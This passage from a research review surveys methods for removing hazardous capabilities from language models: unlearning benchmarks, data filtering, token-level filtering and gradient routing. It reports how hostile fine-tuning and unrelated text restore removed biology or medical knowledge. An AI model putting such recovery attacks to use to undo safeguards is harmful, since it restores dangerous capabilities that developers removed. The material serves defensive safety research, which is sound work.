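BLUR also contains what Hu and colleagues call combined queries. They took four existing unlearning tests, on invented authors, Harry Potter, WMDP and 200 famous people, and joined each forget question to an unrelated retain question in a single prompt. They then checked how much of the original model's answer to the retain question was still there. A score of 1 would mean that the unlearned model's answer contained all the original words in the same order. These are the scores for gradient ascent:

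| Test | Retain question alone | Retain question joined to a forget question |
|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter | 0.31 | 0.14 |
| Famous people | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| WMDP | 0.23 | 0.06 |

The other four methods showed similar falls. Some of the fall may come from the format, since the original model would probably also answer a question somewhat differently when given two at once, and Hu and colleagues don't report its score on the combined prompts. The WMDP models were also badly broken to begin with, and four of the five methods had removed much more than knowledge of hazardous biology. The original model assigned extremely low probability to these models' answers to harmless questions, with a perplexity between 69 and 447, compared with 1.4 for its own answers. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a value of 100 corresponds to choosing blindly among 100 equally likely tokens at every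 step.

Another part of BLUR suggests why ordinary biology text interfered with RMU. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned unlearned models on text that didn't contain the answers to the forget questions, then compared the models' answers with the original model's. For gradient ascent on WMDP, the match rose from 0.12 to 0.31 after training on loosely related text, to 0.17 after general college biology, and to 0.15 after "Lorem ipsum", a meaningless filler text. Since filler can't teach biology, the small rise it produced may partly be recovered fluency, but it may also mean that some of the knowledge was never removed. Whether a model can work out knowledge that was removed is a separate question.

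Hu and colleagues also give an example of real overlap, the question "Is Botox (botulinum toxin) an appropriate treatment for migraines?" The toxin is both a medicine and a potential weapon, and it isn't obvious how a well-unlearned model should reply. The combined queries avoid this problem because it is clear how the model should treat each half. Hu and colleagues therefore expect that a model retrained without the forget data would behave predictably on them, which makes the goal achievable in principle.

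### The same fact in two documents

Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025) built DUSK, a benchmark in which some facts appear in both the forget set and the retain set. They invented 120 professors with 20 facts each, such as a birthplace, an office number and a favourite theorem, and described them in five documents with different styles, including an interview and a list. Sixty professors appear in all five documents, and each document also has 12 professors of its own. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B on all five documents and then tested nine unlearning methods on removing one of them. A perfect method would remove the facts about the 12 professors found only in that document and keep the facts about the 60 who also appear in the others.

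Four of the nine methods combine gradient ascent or negative preference optimization (NPO) with protection for the kept documents. NPO treats the forget document as an example of what the model should not write. A task vector is the change in weights from training on the forget document, and the developer subtracts this change from the model's weights. TAU applies gradient ascent to the best-memorised passages, then subtracts a task vector. In the table, "retain training" means further training on the kept documents, and "retain penalty" means a penalty for changed predictions on them. The last column averages six general tests, and the other scores measure how closely the model's answers match the correct ones.

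| Model | Facts to forget | Shared facts | Facts only in kept documents | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on all five documents | 83.8 | 98.6 | 88.7 | 40.3 |
| Trained without the forget document | 5.2 | 98.3 | 84.8 | 40.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 24.3 | 50.7 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| with retain training | 38.2 | 63.7 | 63.6 | 39.0 |
| with retain penalty | 24.9 | 56.2 | 57.4 | 38.6 |
| NPO | 43.0 | 73.4 | 69.6 | 39.5 |
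| with retain training | 27.1 | 54.4 | 51.1 | 37.8 |
| with retain penalty | 30.4 | 52.7 | 52.8 | 37.7 |
| RMU | 55.1 | 74.0 | 64.0 | 39.1 |
| Task vector | 35.3 | 62.4 | 69.1 | 40.3 |
| TAU | 27.5 | 33.5 | 50.7 | 35.8 |

Every method produced a model that scored between a quarter and two thirds lower on shared facts than the model trained without the forget document, and that still retained much of what it should have forgotten. Scores on general tests fell by at most 12%, and for most methods by much less. As with MMLU and virology, checking only general ability would have missed most of the damage.

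The exact size of the losses depends on when the researchers stopped each run. They stopped after the first pass through the data that brought the score on kept-only facts below 70, so some damage was guaranteed, and several runs overshot to around 50. RMU appears to do little damage to shared facts, largely because it had forgotten the least. NPO with retain training and TAU are easier to compare because they forgot about the same amount (27.1 and 27.5). NPO kept a score of 54.4 on shared facts and TAU only 33.5, a difference that must come from the methods.

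The forget document accounts for part of the result. It describes 72 professors, 60 of whom the model should still know about afterwards, so a method that tries to remove everything in the document mostly targets the wrong facts. Software security has the same problem whenever the exploit write-ups in a forget set also describe how the affected programs work.

### Facts in the same passage

The way facts are arranged in training text also affects how easily some can be removed without losing others. In *Learning-Time Encoding Shapes Unlearning in LLMs*, Wu, Garov and Chaudhuri (2026) trained models on the same facts about invented people in different arrangements, then tried to remove some of the facts using gradient ascent and task vectors. One of their two collections has 862 facts about 100 people, and the other has 20 questions and answers about each of 200 authors. They gave each curve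 of the trade-off between removing the target facts and keeping the rest a single score. A method that removes both groups of facts at the same rate scores about 0.5, and a higher score means that it removes the target facts faster.

When each training text contained a single fact, scores were generally around 0.6 or higher. When a paragraph wove several facts together and the researchers tried to remove only one or a few of them, scores fell to nearly 0.5, except for gradient ascent on one combination of model and data. A score near 0.5 means that unlearning removed the facts meant to be kept about as fast as the targeted ones. Removing every fact in a paragraph worked better, and so did removing single facts from paragraphs that gave each fact its own sentence.

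Training on three paraphrases of every fact also made later removal more effective. Removal was easier when only the facts to be retained were paraphrased, and harder when only the facts to be forgotten were.

The facts were the same in every arrangement, so these differences come from the trained networks rather than the subject matter. Wu and colleagues suspect that when a paragraph weaves several facts together, a model learns them in a correlated way. They cite earlier evidence that a model trained on biographies can attach everything it learns about a person to the internal representation of the person's name. They tested only fine-tuned models and leave open whether the same holds for knowledge from the original training. If it does, removing only some security knowledge would be hard, because a vulnerability report often describes the flaw, the input that triggers it and the fix within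 a few paragraphs.

In *Designing Controllable Benchmarks for LLM Unlearning*, Xiong, Pepe and Chang had a model unlearn a set of BBC News articles and sorted questions about other articles by how many of their people, places and things also appeared in the forget set. The model's answers worsened more on the questions with less overlap. Shared names were therefore a poor guide to the damage in this test, and Wu and colleagues' explanation shouldn't be taken to mean that texts with more in common always suffer more.

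They also found that a better forget set can reduce the damage. When they used gradient ascent to remove the Harry Potter books, the model's score on the books fell by 83% and its score on material it was meant to keep fell by 54%. After they cut redundant text from the forget set, leaving about three quarters of it, the scores fell by 76% and 34%.

### Weak methods or real overlap

Barez and colleagues are more pessimistic about what unlearning can do for safety. They consider privacy its most promising use, because a person's address is a specific item that a developer can identify. They think dangerous capabilities are harder to remove, because the same information in biology or cybersecurity can be used for good or harm, and because a model can combine harmless pieces into something harmful. The capability may therefore survive unless the developer also removes those pieces, which damages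 legitimate work. They call these constraints fundamental, and add that the entanglement of knowledge inside models makes the side effects of a removal hard to predict.

The poor results so far may only show that the methods are weak, and DUSK strongly supports this explanation. A model trained without the forget document scored 5.2 on the facts to forget and 98.3 on the shared facts, so a network that separates the two exists, but none of the nine methods produced one. RMU's trouble with algebra questions is also a fault of the method. If current methods can't even separate one invented professor from another, their failure to separate hazardous virology from introductory virology is weak evidence that the two are inseparable.

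But the reply doesn't refute the argument about dual-use knowledge, which depends mainly on what the knowledge is good for and only partly on failed experiments. The facts in DUSK are also much easier to separate than most skills. Knowing one professor's office number doesn't help anyone work out another's, whereas finding a flaw is a large part of both repairing and exploiting it. A method could therefore score perfectly on DUSK and still damage a model's ability to repair flaws when it removed the ability to exploit them.

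A comparison like the one in DUSK, between a model after RMU and an otherwise identical model that never saw the hazardous papers, would help decide the matter for WMDP. If the second model still did well on introductory virology, RMU's damage there was avoidable. If it did badly too, the original model had learned some of its ordinary virology from those papers, though other training text might be able to replace them. Wybitul and colleagues took another approach, holding the text constant and varying how much structure a network shares between subjects. Li and colleagues worked with finished models that other organisations had released and had no retrained version to compare them with. As Hu and colleagues point out, retraining a large model is expensive, and outsiders often can't get the original training data.

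## Do data filtering and gradient routing separate capabilities more cleanly?

Data filtering and gradient routing shape what a model learns during training, whereas unlearning changes a model that has already been trained. In experiments so far, filtering and routing have removed capabilities much more robustly than unlearning has, and these results are the best evidence that related domains can be separated.

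### Leaving out documents

The simplest filter keeps or drops one document at a time. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, some on the full data and some without documents related to biological weapons. Their filter worked in stages:

1. A language model went through the 24,453 biology papers in the WMDP forget set and listed their key terms, such as "pathogen".
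2. A program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two of them and stayed in.
3. A small classifier, trained on 198,184 example documents, estimated how likely each remaining document was to contain hazardous material. The filter dropped those above a threshold.

The filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training did. A stronger version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search caught, which was 8.42% of documents in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase with more specialised text. The weaker version used the classifier only in the final phase, where it reduced the share removed to 4.96%.

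A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing scores 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped the questions that three other models got right from the answer options alone, which left 868. They also ran a harder test in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare them. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder test. On the 868 questions, they did worse than the unfiltered model, though not as badly as models treated with circuit breaking, an unlearning method that, like RMU, scrambles a model's activations on forget text. The researchers found no damage to unrelated capabilities.

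Filtering and unlearning differed most under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the WMDP papers for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, whereas a few hundred steps are usually enough to defeat earlier safeguards. The filtered models were the most resistant. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but didn't improve the filtered models' scores. If unrelated text can bring knowledge back, the knowledge was probably still in the network, so the filtered models' unchanged scores are good evidence that filtering had kept the knowledge out.

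An attacker can still train the filtered-out knowledge into the model. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps take little compute, but they expect good training text to be harder to get, since the WMDP data and questions cost more than $200,000 to produce. In terms of the reduction argument, filtering raises the attacker's cost by requiring expert data as well as compute.

The filtered models could also still use the missing facts when given them. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts from the WMDP papers, and the filtered models answered them well with the abstract in the prompt. Circuit breaking suppressed this ability, but no defence withstood fine-tuning combined with a supplied abstract. The filter separated a body of facts from the general ability to read and reason about biology, which is probably easier than separating two skills that depend on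 the same reasoning.

*Deep Ignorance* comes close to the comparison that was missing for RMU, between a model trained on the hazardous papers and one that wasn't. But it doesn't settle whether introductory virology can survive filtering. To test harmless biology, O'Brien and colleagues used MMLU's high-school and college biology questions, leaving out virology and medical genetics because they overlap so much with WMDP. Li and colleagues had found that RMU also preserved college biology but damaged virology, so a good score on college biology can't show that filtering removes knowledge more precisely than RMU does.

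In the same month, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a similar study, *Enhancing Model Safety Through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), which used a classifier to pick out documents. Roland and colleagues cite it as evidence that filtering is highly effective at removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

### Leaving out single tokens

Document filters work poorly on text that mixes subjects. In the invented sentence "Insulin lets cells take up glucose, so doctors inject it to treat diabetes", the first half is biology and the second is medicine. A developer who wants to remove only the medicine must either remove the biology with it or keep both. Keeping the medicine is risky because models learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model, learned basic French from short French passages inside English documents.

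In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used a classifier to label every token, then handled the medical tokens in two ways. With masking, the model still reads medical tokens as context for the words around them but is never trained to predict them. Removal also replaces these tokens with a placeholder, so the model doesn't read them either. Masking keeps sentences whole but may let the model learn something about medical words from their surroundings. Removal prevents this but leaves gaps in the text.

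The researchers chose medicine as the restricted domain and biology as the closest domain to keep, because models of the size they could afford to train are too weak to show dangerous capabilities. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages. For the 521-million-parameter model, they varied the filter's strictness so that it removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering consistently gave a lower loss on biology text than document filtering did, which means the model kept more of its biology ability for the same reduction in medical ability.

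The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widened with size. At 1.8 billion parameters, an unfiltered model needed only about 1/7,000 of the compute to predict medical text as well as the model trained with token removal, and about 1/30 to match the one trained with document filtering. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss on MMLU's questions in biology, other sciences or the humanities. When another language model graded answers to common health questions, those from token-filtered models were about a quarter as relevant and coherent as the unfiltered model's, and a tenth as correct. Their answers to everyday requests hardly changed. Rathi and Radford also report that filtering was ten times as robust to hostile fine-tuning as a leading unlearning method.

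The separation of medicine from biology is the cleanest between closely related fields in any of these experiments. It depended partly on how the researchers divided the two. Their medical questions included anatomy, virology and medical genetics, so the model was meant to lose some of the subjects closest to biology. They also removed unrelated tokens from the medical and biological articles used for testing. This makes the measurement more precise, but it also removes much of the text in which the two subjects overlap. A model that reads biology well only when no medicine is involved would therefore do better on this test than in a laboratory.

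### Giving a domain its own parameters

Filters depend on labels, which are expensive and often wrong. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud et al., 2025) cites the hazardous-biology classifier in *Deep Ignorance*. It catches 98% of hazardous documents (its recall), but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous (its precision). A developer who relaxes the filter to keep more useful text also lets more hazardous text through.

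Gradient routing, which Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024, tries to make missing labels matter less. In ordinary training, the algorithm works out for every parameter how a small change would affect the loss on the current text. These values are the gradient, and the algorithm uses them to update the whole network. Gradient routing restricts which parameters a given text can update. Shilov and colleagues' version is called Selective Gradient Masking, or SGTM. It reserves a small part of every layer for the restricted domain and treats each training example according to its label:

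| Training example | Parts of the network that run | Parameters that change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as restricted | all | only the reserved ones |
| Labelled as safe to keep | all except the reserved ones | all except the reserved ones |
| Unlabelled | all | all |

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. By then, examples labelled as safe have trained the rest of the network to work without them. In each layer of the main experiment's model, SGTM reserved one of 32 attention heads, which carry information between words, and 64 of 4,096 hidden units, which process each word's representation.

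Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. They treated all articles that Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled as biology as restricted, 10% of the other articles as safe, and the remaining 90% as unlabelled. They compared SGTM with a weak filter, which dropped only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also dropped articles on medicine, chemistry and earth science because they often contain some biology.

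They expressed the results as compute penalties. A penalty of 38% means an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 38% less compute. A negative penalty means the treated model did better than the ordinary one.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | SGTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and earth science | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

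The weak filter appears to separate biology cleanly from neighbouring subjects, since it removed most of the measured biology ability with only a 7% penalty on those subjects. The strict filter did far more damage to them and lowered the biology score by only one more point. Both filters improved scores on culture and history because training ran for the same number of steps, with other articles replacing the dropped ones.

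The 7% is a low estimate of the damage from removing biology, because the weak filter didn't remove the biology in medical articles. Shilov and colleagues expect a perfect filter to damage related subjects more. Some of this damage comes from overlap between the subjects rather than from how one network is organised internally. The weakly filtered model trained on all the medical articles and still predicted such articles slightly worse, evidently because training on biology articles helps a model predict medical ones.

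SGTM's 38% is harder to judge. Shilov and colleagues argue that SGTM offers the best trade-off, based on comparing models at equal loss on the kept subjects. A filtered model taken from earlier in training, when it was as bad at medicine as the finished SGTM model, is better at biology. So a developer with spare compute could train an SGTM model for longer, recover some medicine and still expect less biology than in a filtered model. With a fixed compute budget, the weak filter preserves much more medicine.

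They repeated the experiment with "Military and Warfare" as the restricted category, and with history, biography and transportation as its neighbours. As with biology, SGTM left a higher loss on military articles than either filter at any given loss on kept articles, but it also ended training with a higher loss on the kept articles. Military history overlaps with biography and general history at least as much as biology overlaps with medicine, so the method doesn't seem to depend on anything peculiar to biology.

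To test whether the biology knowledge was really gone, the researchers fine-tuned each model on a mixture of biology and other articles until its biology loss matched that of the unfiltered model. This took 50 steps, or 13 million biology tokens, after RMU, and 325 steps after the weak filter. The strict filter and SGTM each took 350 steps, or about 92 million biology tokens, so an attacker would have to supply about two thirds as much biology as the original Wikipedia data contained (roughly 137 million tokens). Among models with equal general ability, SGTM's biology loss fell faster at first than the weak filter's, so SGTM seems to have removed some of the knowledge only superficially.

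A developer might want to keep the reserved parameters on for trusted users, but the default version of SGTM works poorly for this. Even with those parameters on, the model had an 85% penalty on biology, presumably because such a small part of the network had to learn so much. Letting biology text also update some shared parameters cut this penalty to 30%. Switching off the reserved parameters then raised it to 88%, compared with 99% for the default version, so the developer gives up some separation to get a model that is competent at biology. Researchers can also use this adjustment to vary how much a network mixes its subjects.

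### Several removable modules in one model

Roland and colleagues developed a related method for models that need several removable capabilities at once. Gradient-routed auxiliary modules, or GRAM, adds a small extra block to every layer for each restricted domain. The rest of the network is the core. Training works as follows:

1. On ordinary text, the core runs and updates. Some of the time, a randomly chosen module runs and updates as well, so that the core gets used to having modules switched on.
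2. On text from a restricted domain, the core and that domain's module both run. The module always updates. The core updates only some of the time, with a probability that the developer sets.
3. When the model is in use, the developer switches on the modules for the capabilities that a particular user may have.

The probability in the second step controls how much restricted text shapes the shared part of the network. To see its effect, Roland and colleagues trained small models on two million AI-written children's stories, sorted into 48 topics, and made four topics removable. The scores below are compute ratios, so a score of 1 means the model performs as well as an ordinary model trained on all 48 topics.

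| Chance that restricted text also updates the core | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 1.04 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

Letting restricted text train the model's core improved performance overall, including on the topics meant to be removed. Keeping that text out of the core made removal more effective but weakened the model, even though the topics were as harmless and loosely related as alien encounters and deadlines. With an intermediate amount of sharing, a developer can get most of the removal and most of the performance.

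To work out these ratios, Roland and colleagues record the baseline's loss about 100 times during training and fit a curve to it:

L(s) = A · (s + s₀)^(−α)

L is the loss after s training steps, and A, s₀ and α are constants that differ between domains. Solving for s gives the step at which the baseline had any particular loss ℓ:

s(ℓ) = (A / ℓ)^(1/α) − s₀

The compute ratio is the step for the tested model's loss divided by the step for the baseline's final loss, and it depends strongly on the exponent α. If s₀ is negligible and the tested model's loss is 5% above the baseline's, the ratio is 1.05^(−10), or 0.61, when α is 0.1, and 1.05^(−5), or 0.78, when α is 0.2. A small rise in loss can therefore produce a ratio that looks like a large drop in ability, especially where the curve is flat.

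The main test used models with 800 million parameters. The core data was 16 billion tokens of educational web pages, general research papers and code in languages other than Lisp. Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp each added about 40 million tokens, or 0.25% of the total. The researchers trained five filtered models for comparison, one on core data alone and four that each added a single domain. GRAM produced the equivalent of all five from one training run and roughly matched them on the core data, the domains kept and the domains removed. Filtering scored 0.99 on core text. GRAM scored about 0.98 on virology with the virology module switched on.

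They also tried MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to give evenly spread predictions on restricted text. It lowered scores on the removed domains, but fine-tuning mostly restored them. GRAM and filtering were more resistant to the same fine-tuning, but it used only about half a million tokens per domain, or 1.3% of that domain's training text. Shilov and colleagues' attacker had about 92 million biology tokens for a model less than a third of the size.

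Another method trains a model on core data and then adds a small set of trainable weights, called a LoRA adapter, for each domain. It did about as well as GRAM with the same training compute. GRAM did better when several domains were on at once, which made the adapters interfere with one another, and when labels were missing.

### Restricted text that nobody labelled

No developer can label everything, so Roland and colleagues repeated the test with labels on only half the training data, using models of 400 million parameters. The filter and the adapter method had to treat unlabelled text as ordinary. GRAM ran and updated the whole network on it, modules included. With the modules or adapters off, the results were:

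| Method, half the labels missing | Core text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA adapters | not given separately | 0.85 |
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |

The filter did poorly because half of the virology papers went into its training data with everything else. GRAM trained on those papers too, and no rule kept them out of the core. Roland and colleagues attribute GRAM's better result to absorption. Once labelled papers have made a module good at virology, unlabelled virology papers tend to change that module more than the core. Switching the module off then also removes much of what the model learned from the unlabelled papers.

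Shilov and colleagues measured absorption more directly with a collection of children's stories in English and Spanish, where Spanish was the restricted domain. They hid the labels on a fifth of the Spanish text (144 million tokens) and switched off the reserved parameters after training. The model then predicted Spanish only as well as an ordinary model trained on all the English and 965,000 Spanish tokens. They define leakage as the second token count divided by the first, which here is 0.7%. For a filter, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns as usual from every restricted token that slips through.

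In Shilov and colleagues' largest model (64 million parameters), leakage stayed at or below 2% even when 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and leakage was lower in larger models. They also measured the gradients without masking. Spanish text produced much larger relative changes in the reserved parameters than English text did, while English produced only slightly larger changes in the rest of the network. The size of the changes therefore doesn't fully explain the low leakage, and they suggest that direction matters too.

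Spanish is an easy case for absorption because nearly every word marks a text as part of the restricted domain. An unlabelled article on repairing memory errors would presumably activate parameters for ordinary programming as well as for exploitation, and nobody has measured where most of the learning would occur. The four domains in the GRAM experiment are somewhat closer to realistic use, because virology papers share most of their vocabulary and format with other papers.

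### Ability that comes from the remaining data

A model that has never trained on a domain still gets a surprisingly high score on it. In the children's stories, filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.78 on topics that their training data didn't contain:

| Method | Ordinary stories | Topics kept | Topics removed | Topics removed, after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
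| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The 0.78 must come from the remaining data, because the model never trained on the removed stories. A story about an alien mostly uses the same words as any other children's story, so a model that has learned those words can predict most of it. Roland and colleagues show this with a story in which a boy wakes to a strange whirring sound. GRAM continued it with a small glowing alien when the alien module was on. When the module was off, the continuation was still fluent but had tiny silver robots working in the fields instead of aliens.

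They found the same thing in technical sentences chosen as illustrations. After they removed virology, the loss on a sentence about the herpes virus rose on words such as "latency" and "viral" but hardly changed on the grammatical words around them. Averaging over the whole sentence combines both kinds of words, so the score looks high even if most of the specialist content is missing.

The score of a perfect filter is therefore a better target than zero. A method that scores far below it has probably damaged general ability as well. For example, DEMix, which gives each domain its own block and has no shared core, had the lowest score of any method in the table on the removed topics, at 0.26, but it did just as badly on everything else.

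In the experiments on research papers, the data left after filtering probably contained some virology too. Roland and colleagues labeled data by source, counting papers from a virology collection as virology and all educational web pages as core. A web page explaining how viruses copy themselves would therefore have stayed in the training data of every filtered model. The virology scores measure only the knowledge that specialist papers add to what is already in the web pages.

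Roland and colleagues trained models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping the restricted text at 1% of the core data. As the models grew, the filtered ones stayed close to the baseline on core text and on virology, the domain they were allowed to keep. Their scores on the removed domains fell. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering. The researchers suggest that a small model improves on virology papers mainly by learning English, which any text can teach, while a large model already knows English and improves mainly by learning virology. They ran the experiment only once at each of the two largest sizes.

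Compute ratios from different studies aren't directly comparable. Roland and colleagues look for an earlier point in one baseline's training, while Shilov and colleagues and Rathi and Radford compare fully trained models of different sizes. The studies also use different amounts of restricted text. Rathi and Radford report a ratio of 1/7,000 for medicine, and GRAM reached 0.60 with half the labels. Both figures measure computing saved, but they don't mean that one method removed thousands of times more than the other.

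### How far the results reach

These experiments rule out the most general claim, that knowledge in a large network is too interconnected to remove one domain without wrecking the rest. Whether a domain can be removed cleanly depends heavily on how the network was trained. The experiments are weaker evidence about separating software exploitation from repair, where the similarity between the removed domain and the closest one kept matters most.

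| Work | Removed | Closest kept material in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | documents on hazardous biology | high-school and college biology, without virology |
| Rathi and Radford | medicine | biology, with medical tokens taken out of the test articles |
| Shilov and colleagues | biology | medicine, chemistry and earth science |
| Roland and colleagues | virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics, Lisp | other removable domains, and a broad mix of web pages, papers and code |

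Only Shilov and colleagues reported sizeable damage to neighbouring subjects, and only they measured these subjects without first leaving out the most overlapping parts. Rathi and Radford's models scored well on biology questions, which is evidence against such damage. But researchers tended to count the border region as part of the removed domain or leave it out of the test. That is reasonable for finding out whether a method works at all, but not for a defender who needs skills from the border region.

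In their cybersecurity test, Roland and colleagues removed about 40 million tokens of research papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems. They kept 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code, from which a model could learn a good deal about how programs go wrong. They didn't test whether any model could find, patch or exploit a flaw. Their score on core text averages code with web pages, and web pages made up 83% of the training data, so a loss of programming ability could be hard to see.

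Separation is also easier because so little of the text is restricted. The four domains make up 0.25% each, so the core keeps nearly all of its training text. Roland and colleagues say that their methods may diverge from filtering when the restricted share is larger. That share is hard to define for software security, because reports and exploit code are easy to find and remove, but models learn to follow what a program does from code in general.

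Models trained without toxic text are sometimes no safer than others, and occasionally less safe. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small set of documents, but not for broad tendencies that a model can pick up almost anywhere. Exploitation seems to involve both. The details of a particular attack technique come from few documents, while the habit of looking for inputs that a programmer didn't expect is part of ordinary testing. If the hypothesis is right, a filter might remove knowledge of the techniques but not the habit.

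Shilov et al. and Roland et al. measured only loss, which isn't enough to tell whether a model can complete a task. O'Brien et al. and Rathi and Radford also had models answer questions, but none of the four studies tested a model on a multi-step task. A model can fail to predict most of the specialist words in security papers and still write a working exploit by trial and error, since it can run the program and see the result.

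None of these models is near the size of a leading commercial one, and the trend with size can be read two ways. The gap between filtered and unfiltered models widens as they grow, which is encouraging. But Rathi and Radford also describe their result as slower improvement on medicine with scale, so filtered models still get better as they grow. A large filtered model may know more medicine than a small unfiltered one, even while it falls further behind an unfiltered model of its own size. The risk of misuse depends on whether the model is good enough to help, which the gap doesn't measure.

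Researchers also disagree about how much mislabelled text a filter can tolerate. Shilov and colleagues cite research finding that the number of deliberately planted documents needed to influence a model stays about the same as models grow, and they conclude that larger models need more accurate filters. Rathi and Radford found that even a poor classifier can work, given enough training compute, if the developer sets it to remove more text. Both may be right, but removing more text to catch the last hazardous passages also removes more harmless ones, most likely those that closely resemble the restricted domain. For a developer trying to remove exploitation, those would include bug reports, crash analyses and patches.

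## Does sharing structure inside the network cause the damage?

Gradient routing confines a domain to its own parameters, which should help only if sharing parameters is part of the reason that removing one skill damages related ones. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, have long believed that it is. Wybitul and colleagues say they were the first to test this belief in a controlled experiment.

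### Why unrelated subjects share neurons

Some sharing is useful. Grammar and the ability to follow an argument help with nearly every subject, so a network doesn't need to learn them twice. But networks also share structure between unrelated subjects. Researchers often find neurons that respond to many unrelated inputs, and *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) describes two possible explanations. One is that ordinary training doesn't reward a network for using a separate neuron for each feature, meaning anything the network keeps track of about the input, such as whether a text is about viruses. The other is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a network has to represent more features than it has neurons, so it stores them in overlapping directions.

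Deleting one feature's direction can damage other features whose directions overlap with it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features. Their directions can be at right angles, so that deleting one leaves the other untouched. With three features, the most even arrangement puts the directions 120 degrees apart. Deleting the first then shortens each of the others to 87% of its length and leaves them pointing in opposite directions, so they cancel out whenever both features are present. The damage is the same even if the features concern unrelated subjects.

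### Six networks trained on the same text

Wybitul and colleagues compared six Wikipedia networks, each with 254 million parameters and trained on the same 3.7 billion tokens. To vary how much the networks mixed biology with other subjects, they reserved a few parameters for biology and applied SGTM for 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps. Ordinary training always came before SGTM, because alternating between them at random would have led to absorption, which separates the subjects strongly even when SGTM makes up a small share of the steps. They left the reserved parameters switched on afterwards because they were using SGTM only to produce networks with different amounts of mixing.

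The researchers then checked that the networks did differ. By three measures of the distance between a network's activations on different subjects, biology moved further from the rest as SGTM increased. Most of the change came between 40% and 60%, so the six networks form a mixed group of three and a separated group of three. As a control, the researchers compared the retain set with the adjacent set (medicine, chemistry and earth science), which SGTM treats alike. These drifted apart too, though only a quarter to a third as much. They suspect that the adjacent articles contain unlabelled biology.

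Next they tried to remove biology from all six networks with three unlearning methods, none of which used any information about the reserved parameters. The methods were RMU, Weight Divergence Regularization and Weighted Gradient Ascent, which trains in reverse on the forget set, concentrating on the tokens the network predicts most confidently, while training normally on the retain set. Each method ran with four to six settings and five random seeds per setting. The researchers stopped a run once the loss on biology went slightly above that of a network that had never seen any biology articles, because any further rise would only mean the network was breaking down.

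They compared the networks at the point where the loss on biology had risen by 0.4, which means the typical probability of the correct next token had fallen by about a third.

| Unlearning method | Damage to the retain set, most mixed network compared with the separated ones | Damage to the adjacent set, same comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted Gradient Ascent | about 4 times as much | about 4 times as much |
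| RMU | about 4 times as much | no clear order |
| Weight Divergence Regularization | about 1.3 times as much, error ranges overlap | slightly more, error ranges overlap |

The adjacent set is the harder test because it is closest to biology and the unlearning methods never trained on it, so nothing protected it. Weighted Gradient Ascent gave the clearest results on both sets, and the networks fell into the same two groups as before. RMU did so little damage overall that its fourfold difference is small in absolute terms, and the network with 20% SGTM broke the pattern by doing as well as the separated ones. Wybitul and colleagues think RMU damaged the adjacent set too little to rank the networks by, and they don't conclude that mixing made no difference there. They didn't use elicitation to check how thorough any of the removals were.

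Earlier studies of entanglement kept the model fixed and varied the data or the unlearning method. Varying the model rules out both as explanations, but as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge, the training may have changed more than how much structure biology shares with other knowledge. For example, the separated networks may have known less biology to begin with, as Shilov and colleagues' SGTM model did even with its reserved parameters on. Weakly learned knowledge may be easier to remove, and measuring each network against its own starting loss wouldn't fully correct for this. SGTM also pushes biology into a small part of the network, so the six networks differ in where biology is stored and in how much structure it shares.

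### Contingent and lasting entanglement

If the mixing did cause the extra damage, some of the difficulty of removing biology came from how the developer trained the network. Sharing of this kind, which a different way of training on the same material would have avoided, is called contingent entanglement. Lasting entanglement comes from overlap between the capabilities themselves, so it remains however the developer trains the network.

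The experiment gives a rough estimate of how much of the damage was contingent. Under Weighted Gradient Ascent, the separated networks had a quarter of the damage of the most mixed network, so at least three quarters of the latter's damage was avoidable. Under Weight Divergence Regularization, the avoidable share was about 23%, and given the error ranges it could be close to zero. The remaining damage isn't necessarily lasting, because SGTM is only one way to train a network and a better one might reduce the damage further. Experiments like this can therefore show that some entanglement is contingent, but they can only put an upper limit on how much is lasting.

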